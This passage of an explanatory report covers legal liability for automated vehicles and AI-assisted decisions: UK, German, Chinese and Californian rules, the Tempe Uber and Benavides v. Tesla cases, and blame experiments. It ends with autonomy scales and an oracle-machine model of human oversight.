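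*Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) reports that the cars the British company Wayve supplies to Uber for the London service run under ordinary private hire licences, which legally require a human driver. The new permit route was still unused in September. The person in the seat has a driver's responsibilities, whatever the software can do.

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) writes technical rules that many countries use to approve vehicles. Its Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in lane on motorways without supervision, and in December 2021 Mercedes became the first manufacturer to win approval under it. Regulation 171 covers assistance systems that the driver must supervise, and Salisbury describes a 2026 series of amendments to it as a possible route to European and British approval for Tesla's system. Neither regulation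 assigns liability. The Law Commissions stressed that each country must work out the civil and criminal consequences for itself.

### Germany, China and California

Under Germany's Road Traffic Act, a vehicle's keeper, who is usually its owner, is strictly liable when the operation of the vehicle kills or injures someone or damages property, with a narrow exception for force majeure. This rule long predates automation and applies whether a human or a computer is driving. The driver is liable too, unless she shows that she was not at fault. Since insurance is compulsory, the keeper's insurer normally pays.

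The German parliament therefore did not need to create a new route to compensation when it legislated for automated driving in 2017. The law allowed drivers to turn their attention away from the road if they remained ready to take over, and it doubled the maximum strict liability for crashes involving such systems. A person who switches the system on is still the driver under the law. A second amendment in 2021 allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas. A human "technical supervisor" must be able to deactivate such a vehicle or approve its manoeuvres from outside. The keeper remains strictly liable and must also insure the supervisor's liability.

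The German approach is simpler for a victim, who doesn't need to find out whether the system was on, but it gives less protection to the person behind the wheel. She counts as a driver, and the keeper's strict liability does not extend to people operating the vehicle. An injured user-in-charge in Britain could claim from the insurer without proving fault, while her German counterpart would generally need extra insurance or a claim against the manufacturer.

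China has moved more cautiously, by issuing permits for particular models. In December 2025 its industry ministry approved the first two Level 3 cars, a Changan model for congested roads in Chongqing at up to 50 km/h and an Arcfox model for roads in Beijing at up to 80 km/h. A 2021 draft revision of the national traffic law would have had the authorities determine the responsibility of both the driver and the system's developer, but it gave no formula for dividing it. Shenzhen's 2022 regulations are more definite. If an automated car is at fault, the driver pays, or the owner or manager if there is no driver. A Level 3 user is therefore initially liable even if the system was driving. Whoever pays can then pursue the manufacturer over a defect.

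In the United States, the federal government regulates how manufacturers build vehicles, and the states mostly regulate drivers and liability. Since 2021 the federal road safety agency has also required companies to report certain crashes involving systems at Level 2 and above. California's Department of Motor Vehicles uses SAE's scale to define an autonomous vehicle as one at Level 3, 4 or 5. A manufacturer needs a permit to put such a vehicle on public roads, and must show that it can pay at least $5 million in damages. A Level 2 system needs no permit, so a company's choice of label affects which rules apply.

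California law treats whoever sits in the driver's seat as the vehicle's operator, or, if the seat is empty, whoever switched the system on. As a result, police long had nobody to ticket when an empty car broke a traffic rule. Since July 2026, a 2024 statute has allowed officers to send the manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". Victims must still rely on ordinary negligence and product liability law.

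The table applies these rules to one crash. A car in a motorway jam hits a motorcyclist who has done nothing wrong. The system is on, nobody has tampered with it, and it has issued no takeover request. The Level 2 driver is not watching the road, the Level 3 user is looking at a permitted screen, and the Level 4 car has nobody in the driving seat. The British column assumes that the 2024 Act is fully in force and that the regulator has authorised the Level 3 and Level 4 features.

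| | Great Britain | Germany | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 | The driver can face prosecution. Her insurer pays the motorcyclist, who must show that she was careless. | The driver can face prosecution. The keeper is strictly liable, and the keeper's insurer pays. | The driver can face prosecution. The motorcyclist must prove her carelessness or a defect. |
| Level 3 | The user is immune. The insurer pays without proof of fault and may claim from the maker. | The user is at fault only if she missed "obvious circumstances". The keeper is still strictly liable, and the insurer pays. | The user is still the operator, with no immunity like the British one. The motorcyclist must prove her carelessness or a defect. |
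| Level 4 | The regulator can sanction the self-driving entity. The insurer pays without proof of fault. | The technical supervisor answers for any mistake of their own. The keeper is still strictly liable, and the insurer pays. | Police can send the maker a notice. The motorcyclist must prove a company's carelessness or a defect. |

The motorcyclist's injuries are the same in all nine cases. In Germany, the driving level makes almost no difference to whether he is compensated. In Britain it matters a great deal, because he must prove carelessness if a human was meant to be watching, but not if the car was driving itself. In California he must prove carelessness or a defect at every level, and this may get harder as the human does less, since a driver's distraction is easier to prove than a software flaw.

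### How long a handover takes

In this crash, the car never issued a takeover request. Liability is harder to assign when a car does issue one and crashes within seconds. Anyone setting a deadline for the user to take over has to know how quickly people can do so, and researchers have not agreed on an answer.

UN Regulation 157 allows at least ten seconds before a car begins its emergency manoeuvre, and the Department for Transport calls this a de facto international benchmark. The UN's broader draft regulation for automated driving systems contained no minimum when the department described it in December 2025, and left each manufacturer to justify its own figure. The British Act contains no number either, and German law requires only a "sufficient time buffer". The Law Commissions report that a literature review published by the government in 2021 found no single accepted takeover time,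 though some earlier reviews considered ten seconds adequate.

Ten seconds is much longer than drivers take to respond on average. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found that the average take-over time was typically just under three seconds. People took longer when they were holding a device or looking away from the road, and responded faster when the situation was urgent. But the average is a poor guide to how long the slowest people take, and they are the ones who would lose their immunity.

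Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, measured how much takeover times vary. They asked 26 people in a simulated automated car on a motorway to take over at various points when there was no emergency. With nothing else to do, participants took between about 2 and 26 seconds, with a median of around 4.5. When they were reading, they took between about 3 and 21 seconds, with a median of around 6. Some people, left to choose their own pace, therefore take much longer than the benchmark allows. They would not necessarily have missed a real deadline, because nothing on the road gave them a reason to hurry.

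Drivers who have taken back the wheel may also not drive well straight away. In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) switched off the automation in a driving simulator, either at regular intervals or after the driver had looked away from the road for a while. In both conditions, drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. At 130 km/h, the top speed that Regulation 157 now permits, a car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds and well over a kilometre in 35.

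These results come largely from simulators, where nobody can get hurt and participants know that researchers are watching them. Real users might respond faster out of fear, or more slowly after months with few requests to take over. Some of those who responded to the Law Commissions doubted that users could safely take over a moving car without far more than ten seconds' warning. Bryan Reimer of MIT suggested basing the warning time on what the user is allowed to do while the car drives itself, since someone absorbed in a film needs longer than someone eating a sandwich.

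The British rules would protect some of these people better than others. If the car's earlier behaviour caused the problem, a user who takes the wheel after eight seconds and then steers unsteadily can argue that she drove as well as a careful and competent driver could in the circumstances. A user who needs twelve seconds when the period is ten has no such argument unless the car then fails to deal safely with the delay. The Commissions wanted manufacturers to disclose how often users are likely to miss the demand. A regulator would probably learn more from that figure than from any average takeover time.

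Some manufacturers have offered to accept liability themselves. In 2015 Volvo's chief executive, Håkan Samuelsson, promised that the company would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was in autonomous mode. Mercedes said in 2022 that it would take responsibility for crashes that its Level 3 system caused while driving. In 2025 the Chinese carmaker BYD promised to cover losses in China from its automated parking feature, which operates at low speeds.

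Such promises help a customer who would otherwise have to prove a defect, but they cover only the period when the system is driving. A manufacturer that pays for everything the system does while it is on can still argue that a crash eleven seconds after a takeover request was the user's fault. A promise to pay also doesn't prevent prosecution, so in places without an immunity like Britain's, the user could have all her damages covered and still face a criminal charge.

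## How blame is divided between the supervising person and the maker

After the 2018 crash in Tempe, Uber settled with the victim's family and the safety driver faced the criminal charge. After a 2019 crash in Florida, a jury put most of the fault on the driver but still ordered the carmaker, Tesla, to pay $243 million. Neither driver was watching the road, because the one in Tempe was looking at a phone and the one in Florida was searching for a phone.

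### Tempe, second by second

The fullest account of the Uber crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The NTSB looks for causes and does not assign fault, and federal law bars its reports as evidence in civil claims for damages.

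The car's sensors detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet away. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It predicted that a new object would stay where it was, and that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along it. For more than four seconds, the software did not predict that she would be in front of the car, although she was walking across the road towards its path.

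| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the neighbouring lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
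| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software planned to steer around Herzberg 1.5 seconds before impact. At 1.2 seconds it could no longer do so, and preventing the collision would have required harder braking than Uber allowed the software to use. (Chesterman's slightly different figures match the early findings.) The software then held off braking for one second. Uber had built in this pause because false alarms might otherwise have made the car brake violently, and the car did not alert the driver when the pause began. When the pause ended, the software could not avoid a collision within its braking limit, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact. The software sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact and began to slow the car gradually. The car hit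 Herzberg at 39 mph.

The alert a fifth of a second before impact came too late to help, but Rafaela Vasquez's job was to watch the road without waiting for one. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and up again about one second before it. During the trip she spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. On the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road. Streaming service records showed a television programme playing on her account throughout.

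The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, and a driver who braked fully within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped in time. The board concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system.

The same report explains why her failure was predictable. It describes her distraction as a typical effect of "automation complacency", the tendency to monitor a system poorly when it rarely fails, and says that humans are very poor at watching automation for failures. Uber had done little about this, and several of its decisions had removed protections:

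- Until the autumn of 2017, two people rode in each test car, one watching the road and the other recording events. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars.
- Cameras filmed the drivers, but supervisors rarely looked at the footage. Over ten months, such checks had caught 18 drivers breaking the rule against phones. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's footage before the crash.
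- Uber switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, because the radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.
- Uber trained its drivers to expect people crossing away from crosswalks, but did not design the software to expect them.

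The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's lax oversight of testing. When Uber resumed testing nine months later, it put a second person back in the car, added a camera system to alert an inattentive driver, and left Volvo's automatic braking on. These changes were available, or nearly so, before the crash, so it is hard to see the driver's distraction as the whole explanation.

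### Who answered for it in law

The county attorney in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had previously worked with Uber, so the office passed the decision on charges to neighbouring Yavapai County. In a one-page letter, the Yavapai County Attorney, Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. Polk gave no reasons in it, so it is unclear whether the obstacle was the evidence or the difficulty of fitting a company's many small decisions into a criminal offence. Polk sent the case back to Maricopa County and advised that an expert establish what the person in the driver's seat could have seen.

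Prosecutors there charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The court also ordered her to pay restitution to the victims, including insurance companies, according to Armstrong and Getty's *Backup Driver Of Self-Driving Uber Pleads Guilty In Pedestrian Death Case* (2023). NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that her lawyers said the television programme had been playing on one phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a work messaging app on another. They also argued that Uber should share the blame for sending her out alone. The prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only", which was to keep her eyes on the road.

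Eleven days after the crash, the lawyer for Herzberg's husband and daughter said that the matter with Uber had been resolved (Vanian, 2018, *Uber Settles With Family of Victim Killed in Self-Driving Car Accident*). Neither side disclosed the terms. Courthouse News found no indication that the family had filed a lawsuit, so no civil court had occasion to hold Uber liable or clear it. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless states that both criminal and civil liability fell on Vasquez and that Uber was "absolved of all legal liability". This is right about criminal liability but misleading about civil liability.

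Uber presumably paid, but its confidential settlement did not disclose the amount or establish fault. Because Vasquez's conviction is public, anyone who looks only at court decisions will overestimate how much of the responsibility fell on her. According to Insurance Journal (2019), the family also claimed $10 million from the city of Tempe, arguing that a brick path across the central reservation encouraged people to cross there.

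Prosecutors treated Vasquez as a driver even though the NTSB described the software as Level 4. That was the level the software was intended to reach, which is how SAE classifies prototypes.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its driver assistance system, Autopilot, switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend Dillon Angulo were standing beside it. The crash killed Benavides Leon and severely injured Angulo.

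McGee settled with the plaintiffs separately. Benavides's family and Angulo took Tesla to trial in federal court in Miami, where a jury in August 2025 found the company 33 per cent responsible and McGee 67 per cent. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives the compensatory damages as $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, and the punitive damages as $200 million.

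The jury valued the plaintiffs' whole loss at about $129 million. Florida generally makes a defendant pay only for its own percentage of fault, so Tesla owes a third of that in compensatory damages, or $42.6 million, and does not have to cover McGee's share of about $86 million. Punitive damages punish a defendant's own conduct, so they are not divided by fault. They make up more than four-fifths of what Tesla owes, which is why its total is far more than a third of the plaintiffs' loss.

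The plaintiffs argued that the car was defective because it lacked three things:

- geofencing, which would have stopped McGee from using Autopilot on that kind of road;
- a camera to check that he was paying attention;
- automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane.

They also argued that Tesla had not warned drivers adequately and had encouraged them to trust the system too much. In closing, their lawyer said the name "Autopilot" showed Tesla was willing to mislead people, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*.

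Tesla blamed McGee because he was steering and pressing the accelerator, which overrode the system's control of speed. The company also argued that the jury should not have heard about Elon Musk's public claims for Autopilot. In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, holding that the evidence "more than supported" it. Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla had by then turned down a chance to settle for $60 million.

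Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. Business groups and the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed briefs supporting Tesla in July 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as pending, and the latest update it lists is its own July brief. The verdict therefore stands for now, but it is one jury's finding and does not bind other courts.

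Even if the appeals court upholds the finding of liability, it could reduce the payment. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the three states want the court at least to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. The result would depend on which compensatory figure the court uses. Three times Tesla's share is about $128 million, which would bring its total down to roughly $170 million. If the court uses the whole loss of $129 million, the $200 million punitive award is about one and a half times that figure and needs no reduction.

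### Why the Level 2 label did not protect Tesla

Autopilot was a Level 2 system, so in SAE's terms McGee was the driver throughout and had to watch the road. This did not end the case against Tesla, because the level specifies who performs the driving task, while product liability depends on whether the manufacturer sold a reasonably safe product. Both the driver and the manufacturer can therefore be at fault. McGee drove carelessly, but Tesla could still have made it too easy for him to do so.

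Florida courts use two tests for a defect. Under one, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it as intended "or in a reasonably foreseeable manner". Under the other, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and leaving that design out made the product unsafe. Both tests cover foreseeable misuse, and by 2019 an inattentive Level 2 driver was easy to foresee. After a driver died in a Tesla in Williston, Florida, in 2016, the NTSB had asked six manufacturers of Level 2 systems to find better ways of sensing whether drivers were engaged.

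The best statement of the case against liability is the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which three other trade associations joined. It makes four main arguments.

The first is about timing, because Florida law judges a design by the state of the art when the manufacturer made the product. The Chamber says the three missing features were not customary in 2019, which fairly describes most cars. But General Motors had been selling a Cadillac with both geofencing and a driver-facing camera since 2017, so at least two of the features were feasible. A jury could reasonably treat them as an alternative design even if few competitors had adopted them.

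The Chamber also argues that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented this crash, because McGee overrode the assistance himself. This is a strong objection to the claim about automatic braking, since a car that brakes while the driver is pressing the accelerator creates its own risks. It is weaker against geofencing and the camera, which would have acted earlier. If Autopilot had not switched on, McGee would have known that he had to do all the driving and might not have reached for the phone, though nobody can be very confident of that.

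Automatic braking for objects outside the lane also involves a trade-off, because it could make a car brake for threats that don't exist, and the car behind might run into it. Uber had the same worry when it built the one-second pause into its software. Finally, the Chamber says a manufacturer need not warn people of something as obvious as the danger of driving while distracted. The plaintiffs answer, in effect, that the danger was less obvious to someone persuaded by Tesla's marketing that the car could drive itself.

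The Chamber predicts that such verdicts will lead manufacturers to leave out new safety features, since Tesla would not have faced this claim if it had never offered Autopilot. That may be true of some features. But the plaintiffs complained that Tesla sold Autopilot without the means to keep drivers attentive, and a manufacturer could also respond to the verdict by adding those safeguards.

The defence that a driver overrode the system will come up again. According to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*, the NTSB found that a Tesla driver who crashed into a house in Texas and killed a woman inside had pressed the accelerator all the way down. The full press seems to make this a harder case for plaintiffs than McGee's, though much would depend on what the driver believed the car was doing.

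Makers can also face liability for how they market a system. In a California case over a Model S that hit a parked fire engine in 2023, killing the driver and injuring his brother, the judge let a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation go ahead and held that the name "Autopilot" was misleading. Tesla settled on confidential terms in September 2026, shortly before a jury would have heard the case, according to a Chinese-language report from 凤凰网, *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). A Level 2 label is no defence to such a claim and helps the plaintiff, who can compare what the company told engineers and regulators with what it told customers.

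### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) names the pattern that many people saw in Tempe. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator can similarly absorb the blame, protecting the technology and its maker's reputation. The operator may be partly at fault, but Elish claims that people assign the operator more responsibility than her control over the system warrants, sometimes by design and sometimes by accident.

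Elish's main aviation example is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the tubes that measured the aircraft's airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. One of the co-pilots pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, and the crew did not recover in the roughly four and a half minutes before it hit the sea. The stall warning made things worse by falling silent when the measured airspeed became too low for the computer to accept as valid, then starting again when the pilot correctly lowered the nose. Much of the coverage focused on the pilots' mistakes, but Elish emphasises that automation had left them with little practice in flying by hand at high altitude, and then returned control to them at the worst possible moment.

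She finds the same pattern at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the system had signaled it to close. The operators believed the valve was shut and cut back the flow of cooling water.

In *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!* (2015), a history of accountability in American aviation, Elish and Tim Hwang had concluded more generally that responsibility for accidents stayed with the pilot as automation took over more of the flying. The pilots of flight 447 did make a serious error, so the question is how much of the accident that error explains.

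Vasquez partly fits the idea. Only she was prosecuted, although Uber had removed her colleague, disabled the backup braking and left her with a task that people do badly. But unlike the pilots, she had no confusing instruments to interpret. She had a clear view, a working brake pedal and enough time, yet she had been looking away for much of the trip. Human weakness limited her control more than the machine did. Uber also faced consequences. It settled, Arizona's governor suspended its testing, and it closed its Tempe operation two months after the crash.

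In *Benavides*, the moral crumple zone largely failed to protect Tesla, the manufacturer. The jury assigned most of the fault to the driver, as Elish's account would predict, but the verdict left Tesla with the largest payment. If Tesla loses its appeal, it will have paid for a crash in which the driver was at least as careless as Vasquez.

The two outcomes conflict less than they seem to, because one came from criminal law and the other from civil law. The Arizona prosecutor had to decide whether to charge someone, and a distracted driver's conduct fits a criminal offence much more easily than a company's staffing policy does. The Florida plaintiffs wanted compensation, so they had good reason to sue the party that could afford to pay, and they could ask a jury to divide the fault. Together, the two kinds of law usually leave the individual at risk of a criminal record and the company paying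 compensation. A California case shows the individual's criminal risk at Level 2. According to NHPR, prosecutors there charged a Tesla driver with vehicular manslaughter in 2022 over a crash on Autopilot that killed two people, in what was believed to be the first felony case of its kind.

Elish's idea of the "moral crumple zone", in which the human operator takes the blame for a system's failure, describes criminal liability better than it describes who pays compensation. How well it appears to fit also depends on what becomes public. Companies tend to settle before trial, as Uber and Tesla both did, and their share of responsibility often stays hidden because the agreements are confidential.

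### Whom people blame when both make mistakes

Juries and prosecutors bring ordinary intuitions about blame to these cases, and psychologists have tested those intuitions with hypothetical crashes. The best-known paper is *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), by Edmond Awad, Sydney Levine and colleagues. Participants read about a car that killed a pedestrian while control was shared between a main driver and a second driver who could step in. The researchers varied which driver was a human and which was a machine.

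In some versions only one driver made a mistake, for example when the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver wrongly overrode it. Participants then mostly blamed the driver who had erred, whether human or machine. In other versions both drivers erred, because the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the second driver failed to step in. Participants then reduced the machine's share of the blame and blamed the human more, whether the human was the main driver or the backup. In the Tempe case, the machine was driving and the human backup failed to intervene.

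Awad and his colleagues concluded that if juries underreact to faulty software whenever a human has also made a mistake, lawsuits will put too little pressure on manufacturers, and regulators should set safety standards directly. In *Benavides*, the jury's 67 to 33 split matches the experiments reasonably well, but the punitive damages do not look like an underreaction. One explanation is that participants in the experiments read a short description of a crash, while the jurors heard weeks of evidence about what the company knew, what it had left out and how it had advertised the car. Another is that this jury was unusual. One verdict is not enough evidence to choose between these explanations.

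Later experiments have broadly supported the idea that people tend to blame the human. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (2022), Niek Beckers, Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues tested whether people assigning blame consider how automation affects a driver's ability to take over. Participants recognised that the driver was less able to avoid the crash, but still blamed the driver more than the vehicle or its manufacturer. This result is closer to Elish's claim than the earlier one, because participants assigned blame that they themselves had reason to think excessive.

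Franklin, Awad and Lagnado compared a fully automated car with a human driver in the same difficult situations in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (2021), and participants blamed the automated car more. People seem to be lenient towards machines when there is also a careless human to blame, rather than in general. If so, putting a person behind the wheel may reduce the blame on the manufacturer even when that person adds little to safety.

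### Doctors who follow or reject AI advice

Unlike a safety driver, a doctor who uses an AI system has time to think and must make her own decision in every case. Mock-juror studies test whether agreeing with the system protects her from blame when the patient is harmed.

For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer surveyed a representative sample of 2,000 American adults. Each participant read one of four scenarios in which an AI recommended either the standard treatment or an unusual one, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. In all four, the doctor's choice harmed the patient. Participants then judged whether the doctor should be liable.

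When the AI recommended standard care, doctors who accepted the advice faced less risk of liability than doctors who rejected it. When it recommended something unusual, doctors who rejected the advice and gave standard care gained no comparable protection. Legal scholars had worried that the law would punish doctors for following unconventional AI advice, but the researchers concluded that it is unlikely to discourage the use of such systems. The result is less reassuring for doctors who act as a check on the AI, because standard care is normally the safest course in a malpractice case and seems to protect them less when an AI has advised something else.

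Michael Bernstein, Brian Sheppard and colleagues studied missed diagnoses in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025). More than 1,300 American adults read about a patient suing a radiologist who had overlooked either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used AI and whether the AI had found the abnormality. The table gives the approximate share of participants who sided with the patient.

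| | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% | 65% |
| The AI also missed it | 50% | 64% |
| The AI found it, but the radiologist did not | 73% | 79% |

The radiologist fared 14 to 17 percentage points worse with jurors when she disagreed with an AI that turned out to be right, and at most six points better when she agreed with one that turned out to be wrong, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The scan and the mistake were the same in every version, so she did no worse a job in any of them, but the AI's correct answer gave jurors something to hold against her.

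It is partly reasonable to blame a radiologist more for a mistake made after an AI warning, because the warning makes the mistake less excusable. But jurors see only the one warning that mattered, and a radiologist may dismiss many false warnings for every real one. Participants were more lenient when the researchers told them how often the AI was wrong, at least in the brain-bleed case. A hospital's lawyer would therefore want to present the system's error rate as evidence, but the hospital could supply it only if it had measured it.

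Neither study let participants blame a manufacturer, and the mock jurors answered alone online, without deliberating or hearing experts, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a real jury would do. The direction of the effect matters more, because doctors will respond to it. A radiologist who expects heavy liability for rejecting a correct alert has a reason to accept doubtful ones, which could lead to unnecessary tests for patients. This legal incentive would also add to automation bias, even though the hospital employs the radiologist to disagree with the machine when it is wrong.

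## Autonomy levels for decision software, medical AI and AI agents

The SAE driving levels divide one task between a person and a system. Software that scores loan applicants, reads scans or books travel has no such standard task, so the designer of a scale must first choose what to grade. Existing scales grade who makes the choice, how much harm a wrong decision would do, how much of a professional's work the software takes over, or how much freedom its user allows it.

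### Ten levels and four stages

The oldest of these scales grades who makes the choice. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew it up at MIT in 1978 for a report on remotely operated undersea vehicles. In the version that most people now cite, the computer does the following:

1. It offers no help, and the human decides and acts.
2. It offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
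4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out that suggestion if the human approves.
6. It gives the human a limited time to veto the suggestion, then carries it out.
7. It acts, then tells the human.
8. It acts, and tells the human only if asked.
9. It acts, and tells the human only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and ignores the human.

A person is in the loop up to level 5, on the loop at level 6 and out of it from level 7. The step from 5 to 6 changes what happens when the person does nothing. If a bank employee falls behind with her work, a level 5 system holds refusals until she gets to them, while a level 6 system sends them without her.

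The ten levels mostly describe the choice itself and leave out the work that leads up to it. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens therefore split the work into four stages, each of which can have its own level. For example, a lender might buy scores from a credit agency but require an employee to approve every refusal.

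| Stage | What happens | Degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering | The agency's computers collect payment records | High, since nobody checks individual entries |
| Analysis | A model turns the records into a score | High, and the employee sees only the result |
| Decision | The lender's software recommends refusal below a cut-off, and the employee approves or overrules it | Moderate, at level 5 |
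| Action | The software sends the letter and closes the file | High |

On the ten-level scale, this is a level 5 system with a human in the loop, but dividing the process into four stages shows that the human takes part in only one. OQ, the woman whose loan application led to the SCHUFA judgment, complained about wrong data. That is a fault in the first stage, and giving the human more authority at the third would not have helped anyone find it.

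Parasuraman and his co-authors advised designers to choose the level of automation for each stage separately, considering first its effect on the person's workload, awareness and skills, then its reliability and the consequences of mistakes. They accepted high automation of information gathering and analysis where it is reliable, but wanted only moderate automation of decisions when errors have serious consequences. The lender in the table roughly follows this advice, but its employee still has very little to decide. Once the analysis has reduced an applicant to one number and the lender has fixed a cut-off, the decision is nearly complete before it reaches her, so the stages are less separate in practice than in the model.

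### The human as an oracle

Chiodo and colleagues describe the employee's contribution more exactly by borrowing the oracle machine from computability theory, the study of what programs can and cannot compute. An oracle is an imaginary device that instantly answers a program's queries during a calculation. In their account, the decision process is the program and the human is the oracle. A human intervention counts as a query even if it is uninvited.

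Many exchanges between a program and a person make no difference to the result. Chiodo and colleagues therefore define a "real query" as one where different answers send the program down different paths and it could still end with more than one output. The power to halt the program doesn't count, because halting produces no output. This gives three types of human involvement, which match three ideas in computability theory:

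| Type | Real queries | Formal counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None, though the human can stop the program | A total function, meaning that the program produces an output for every input by itself |
| Endpoint action | Exactly one, and the human's answer is the output | A many-one reduction, which turns the whole problem into one question |
| Involved interaction | More than one, with no limit fixed in advance | A Turing reduction, which can ask further questions and calculate between them |

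Under trivial monitoring, an employee can only release or stop the software's decision, and so can block a loan but can't grant one. If the software refuses an applicant who has recently moved to the country and has no credit history, stopping the refusal letter leaves her without an answer or a loan. If the software approves her, stopping the approval has much the same effect as a refusal.

With endpoint action, the software presents the score and the file, and the employee decides the result by choosing a full loan, a smaller loan or a refusal. With involved interaction, the software might ask her what information should replace the missing credit history. She suggests rent payments, and the software recalculates, then asks whether the applicant's postcode is relevant. Her answer affects the next calculation and perhaps the next question.

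Asking many questions does not by itself make an interaction "involved". If the software always asks the same twenty yes-or-no questions, a programmer could in principle replace them with one question at the end that offers every combination of answers. The two designs are almost the same computationally, but the single question would have 2<sup>20</sup> (more than a million) possible answers, too many for any employee to read. The mathematics therefore measures how much a person could influence the result, but not how hard that would be.

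The paper's treatment of the SCHUFA case has a related difficulty. The paper says the case looked like endpoint action but became trivial monitoring, because the lender's employee considered only the score. But if she had the authority to grant the loan anyway, the query put to her was real by the paper's definition, however mechanically she answered it, because the definition depends on which answers were possible and not on how she behaved. The paper acknowledges that auditing is hard, since it is easy to show that a human is in the loop but much harder to show how much the human will do. A designer could also ask people real but pointless questions that the machine could answer itself, such as "What is 1+1?"

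Chiodo and colleagues think involved interaction has the greatest potential for safety. A program that can consult its oracle repeatedly can solve more problems than one that consults it once, and the person gets more chances to notice a mistake. But unlike a mathematical oracle, a real employee can get tired or misunderstand the question. Each extra question is also another opportunity for the employee to make an error, and Chiodo and colleagues list fatigue and accumulated bias among the risks.

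Things can go badly wrong even when a person has only one question to answer. The fire alarm at Notre-Dame cathedral in 2019, which has been classified as endpoint action, sent the monitoring office the message "fire" without an exact location. The employee on duty, who was on his third day, sent a guard, who climbed to the attic of the wrong building. More than half an hour passed before anyone called the fire brigade.

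More human involvement also makes responsibility harder to trace. When the employee chooses from a final list, a court can see what she chose. If she suggested using rent payments and the software then gave them too much weight, a court might not be able to tell, even from a complete log, whose contribution caused the bad loan. Chiodo and colleagues call this trade-off unavoidable. That seems too strong for a system whose calculations someone could rerun with different input from the employee, but the warning is fair for long exchanges with a language model, where each reply changes what the person asks next.

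### Scales that carry duties or liability

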